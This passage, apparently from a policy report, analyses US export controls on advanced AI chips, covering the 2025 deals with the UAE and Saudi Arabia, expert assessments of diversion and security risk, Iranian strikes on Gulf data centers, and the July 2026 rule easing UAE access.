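The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, and it negotiated with individual countries instead. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that this approach would overwhelm the responsible officials with dozens of negotiations and thousands of license decisions, and that the United States would then either give away too much or accidentally hold up its own exports.

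### Whether limits drive buyers elsewhere

Critics of the Diffusion Rule argued that countries facing limits would look for other suppliers. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicts that dividing the world into favored and restricted countries would probably fail and might backfire. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raises the possibility that a bloc of middle-tier countries could pursue a "Third Way" instead of choosing between the United States and China. In *America Last* (2025), Oracle, which sells cloud services abroad and had an obvious interest in the outcome, complained that the list of favored countries left out huge markets such as India and Brazil.

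Supporters replied that buyers had no other supplier. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that China could not make enough AI chips for its own companies. He said nobody had found a data center outside China with the equivalent of 10,000 to 20,000 H100s in Chinese-made chips. Buyers would also have to rewrite software they had built for Nvidia's chips. Heim had found only two systems trained on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips in a database of about 700 AI systems, which had hardware information for 260 of them.

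This evidence rebuts the critics only as of January 2025. Heim himself thought the policy was most likely to fail if officials assumed China would stay weak, and he wanted intelligence agencies to keep checking that assumption. The Center for a New American Security endorsed the rule's security aims but reported that its complexity had caused substantial concern among partner countries (CNAS, 2025). A partner with no good alternative today may still start paying for one if it expects Washington to cut it off.

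Sastry and colleagues warn that China may "decouple" by building its own supply chain, and this warning could apply to such partners too. The researchers expect a country that cannot buy the best chips to first smuggle them, rent them or use larger numbers of worse ones, and they think a separate supply chain would be extremely difficult to build.

Decoupling would weaken the threat to refuse future licenses even if the new supplier were small. Suppose, in the example of 500,000 chips, that another country could replace half of the chips that retire each year with chips of equal quality. After two years the host would have 375,000 chips instead of 250,000. If the supplier could replace all of them, the host would still have 500,000.

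## How the researchers judged the UAE and Saudi deals

President Trump announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates during a tour of the Gulf in May 2025. Researchers judged the deals within days or weeks, before anyone had published how many chips each buyer would get or on what conditions. Since then, a war with Iran and a new US export rule have changed the risks and the terms.

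### What was official and what was only reported

The US Commerce Department's press release on the UAE deal, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a five-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, beginning with a one-gigawatt data center. G42, the holding company through which Abu Dhabi runs most of its AI ventures, would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. Only the big US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power. The release does not give the number of chips involved.

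Semafor reported a preliminary agreement to let Abu Dhabi import 500,000 advanced chips a year. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, G42 would receive a fifth of the chips, and US companies running data centers on the Abu Dhabi campus would receive the rest.

The Saudi deal consisted largely of company announcements. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips to a 500-megawatt data center for Humain, a new company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* also lists a $10 billion partnership between Humain and the chip designer AMD, and an "AI zone" on which Amazon and Humain planned to spend more than $5 billion.

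### Why the unit matters

The reports did not make clear what counted as one chip. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) takes the 500,000 to be H100s. But Nvidia was already selling its next generation, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that one of those chips, the GB200, performs like about 2.5 H100s. The table shows how much depends on the answer, with all quantities in H100-equivalents:

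| | If the chips are H100s | If the chips are GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| G42's share per year | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| G42's share after two years | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Time for G42 to reach 320,000 | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Time for G42 to reach 400,000 | 4 years | 1.6 years |
| All buyers after two years | 1 million | 2.5 million |

G42 would have stayed under the AI Diffusion Rule's 2027 cap of 320,000 for an approved foreign company if the deal's chip numbers referred to H100s, but would have passed that cap early in the second year if they referred to GB200s.

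The larger figure seems more likely. When the Commerce Department approved the first sales in November 2025, it counted them in GB300s, a still newer chip. Shipping 500,000 chips a year for five years would also total 2.5 million. Lennart Heim of RAND calculated that the full campus could support that many of Nvidia's B200s, the processors in a GB200, though the match may be a coincidence.

### The verdicts of 2025

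Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, both then at the Carnegie Endowment, published their assessment the day after the campus announcement. They proposed judging any such deal by the number of chips, the companies receiving them, the security terms and the concessions Washington gets in return.

The researchers considered exporting tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk, provided the main aim was to keep frontier development in the United States. That many chips would still be enough for some military and intelligence work, but the researchers thought a stricter limit would be impractical because customers around the world can already rent clusters of that size. By this standard, Humain's first 18,000 chips did not threaten the American lead.

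The researchers set a threshold for Saudi or Emirati companies of around 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years, which would put the buyers on course to build frontier-scale data centers. More than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster, and the administration was reportedly considering a deal of that size with G42. Even if the chips were all GB200s, the one-fifth share that the press later described would have given G42 about 500,000 H100-equivalents after two years, which is above the first threshold but well below the second.

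The researchers wanted companies that receive many chips to cut ownership ties with China and remove equipment made by Huawei and other blacklisted firms. They did not want to ban all Chinese cloud customers, because customers who depend on foreign cloud services give the United States some influence. The concession they prioritized was a limit on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chipmaking. They distrusted the promised investments in the United States because such totals often include projects already underway. They also doubted that chips alone would let the Gulf states train competitive models, since those states are short of talent.

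Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, was more favorable. She wants the United States to keep the frontier of AI training at home and in its closest allies, such as Australia and Britain, while supplying partners elsewhere with "subfrontier" computing power. The Gulf states would get secure data centers, with safeguards to ensure they never overtake the United States in compute. She argues that supplying partners crowds out Chinese technology, whereas relying mainly on restrictions encourages them to look for other suppliers.

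Egan's condition is hard to reconcile with the campus as announced. Combs (2025), in *UAE chip deal*, quotes Heim as saying the site was "bigger than all other major AI infrastructure announcements we've seen so far." A campus that size would put frontier-scale computing in Abu Dhabi no matter who operated it. To meet her condition, the United States would have to build even more at home, or the UAE would have to build less than it planned.

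Heim's comment was about scale, and he did not call the deal good or bad. Before the deals, he had helped write CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, whose authors toured a G42 data center. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its security matched typical US commercial standards, and Heim and his coauthors found no evidence against this. They were less sure that commercial-grade security would be enough against state-sponsored attackers, in the UAE or in the United States.

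Goodrich, the RAND adviser, came closest to making the dispersal argument. He told Axios that whoever controls most computing power will control the future of AI, and asked "how much control do you have?" over hardware in a distant desert. He expected US companies to remain the largest users of chips in the region, but also expected the Gulf states to keep their economic and security ties with China. His remarks and Heim's are brief, and neither man was stating an official position of RAND or GovAI.

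The industry analysts Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) were more confident. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, they argued that the deals strengthened America's claim to AI leadership and raised real concerns, all of which Washington could address.

### The administration's defense

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mainly argued that American companies would operate the data centers and manage the cloud services. He also said the agreement contained strong guarantees against diversion. The reported split of the chips, under which 80 percent would go to US companies, supports his point about operators. The White House AI adviser David Sacks added that the UAE would pay for AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE," as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

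If the UAE kept that promise, it would partly address Egan's concern about the American lead, but it would not give Washington any more control over the chips in Abu Dhabi. The 80 percent share does help with control, since Washington has more power over American operators than over local ones. But Just Security pointed out that G42 might own the whole cluster and rent most of it to US companies. It was also unclear who could use the data centers remotely, what information the US government would receive and how it could punish violations.

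Officials also argued that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not. This was not a strong argument in the spring of 2025. The first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips, while the UAE was to get 500,000 better American chips every year.

### The approvals of November 2025

For six months after the announcements, the government approved few if any of the promised sales. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that "both companies", G42 and Humain, could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, without specifying whether they had to share that number. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported from the department's emailed statement that the limit was 35,000 each.

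If a GB300 counts for about as many H100s as a GB200, each company could buy roughly 87,500 H100-equivalents. That is less than a quarter of the amount that worried Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, and far less than the companies wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain said on the day of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000.

The department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said it would monitor compliance, but its statement doesn't describe the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) welcomed the approvals as a regulatory precedent for working with other countries on AI. The approvals also suggest that the license requirement worked at this stage. Officials used it to keep the first sales small and attach conditions, and according to Just Security, they reportedly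 held back approval until they had pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

### Data centers as military targets

None of the four Carnegie tests covers physical attack. As conflict approached in early 2026, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin warned in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* that Iran and its allies could target data centers, their power supply and undersea cables, just as they had attacked oil facilities in earlier conflicts. They also thought the United States would lose some influence over how countries govern AI by exporting the technology, even if American firms ran the platforms.

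The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against US-operated data centers in the Gulf (Baker Institute, 2026). In March, drones damaged three Amazon sites. They did not hit the new Abu Dhabi campus, but Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened it in a video. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles struck its Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed.

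The attacks also weakened the business case for building in the Gulf. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security describes a model with a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing half a percent of capital spending. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

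By September the UAE government was revising its plans for the campus because of the war, according to six people familiar with the project who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites.

Smaller sites would be harder to destroy in one attack, but also harder to spot and inspect. They would do little to stop the Emirati government from taking control of the chips, because the protection Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had in mind depends on dividing the chips among companies, not buildings.

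### The July 2026 rule

The UAE gained much easier access to chips on July 10, 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the buyers that no longer need a license for advanced AI chips in the UAE:

- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces
- G42 and Core42, another Emirati AI company
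- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license or must apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user have approval. The exemption expires for G42 and Core42 on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply for approval like other firms.

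The Commerce Department now relies on a worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule to keep controlling sales to unapproved buyers in the UAE. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the administration stopped enforcing the rule but never formally repealed it.

The department justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support during the war and its own trade controls. The department keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help prevent diversion.

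A July 2026 article in Just Security was much more critical. It argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments, and that Washington appears to have received no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It also points to financial ties between the Trump family and G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency firm. The rule does badly on the Carnegie tests because it sets no limit on the number of chips, favors a state-backed company and gives up the licenses through which officials had set security terms.

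The article also warns that Chinese companies could now use Emirati data centers remotely, because the limits on such access had been conditions of the export licenses. That risk is real but smaller than it was. The July rule left other restrictions in force, including those on chips for companies headquartered in China and for some military uses. The department's November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies may also cover G42, because G42's exemption does not override restrictions based on who uses the chips and for what.

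Washington has also made its strongest threat, refusing G42 a license, harder to carry out. G42 no longer needs a license, so officials would first have to take the company off the approved list. The April 2027 deadline gives them an occasion to do so. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors, which would give the US government more oversight of it, although the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

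### What had been built by December 2026

Much less computing power had reached the Gulf than the announcements suggested. Before the July rule, G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size. Satellite images showed that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was continuing despite the war. Its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026. In mid-November, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire release published by IT Business Net, still described them as "supposed to be live this year."

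That first stage, at 200 megawatts, is 4 percent of the planned five gigawatts. Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the first stage could hold about 70,000 chips, or 175,000 H100-equivalents. Even fully equipped, it would have less than half the computing power that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy associated with a path to the frontier.

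Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. It also runs a system of AMD chips, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*. In October 2026 it announced a further 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed US customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, puts that expansion at about 27,000 GPUs, less than a twentieth of the 600,000 Humain had said it would buy. The first phase was to start in late 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027.

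Winter-Levy told Hancock in November that he expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts after the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but to pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals.

The critics' fear of diversion remains a prediction. Even Just Security's attack on the July rule cites no documented case of chips leaving a G42 or Humain site for China. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because few chips had arrived and the first shipments had stricter conditions than later ones. No one has published an inventory for G42 or Humain like the one that exposed the gap at Megaspeed.
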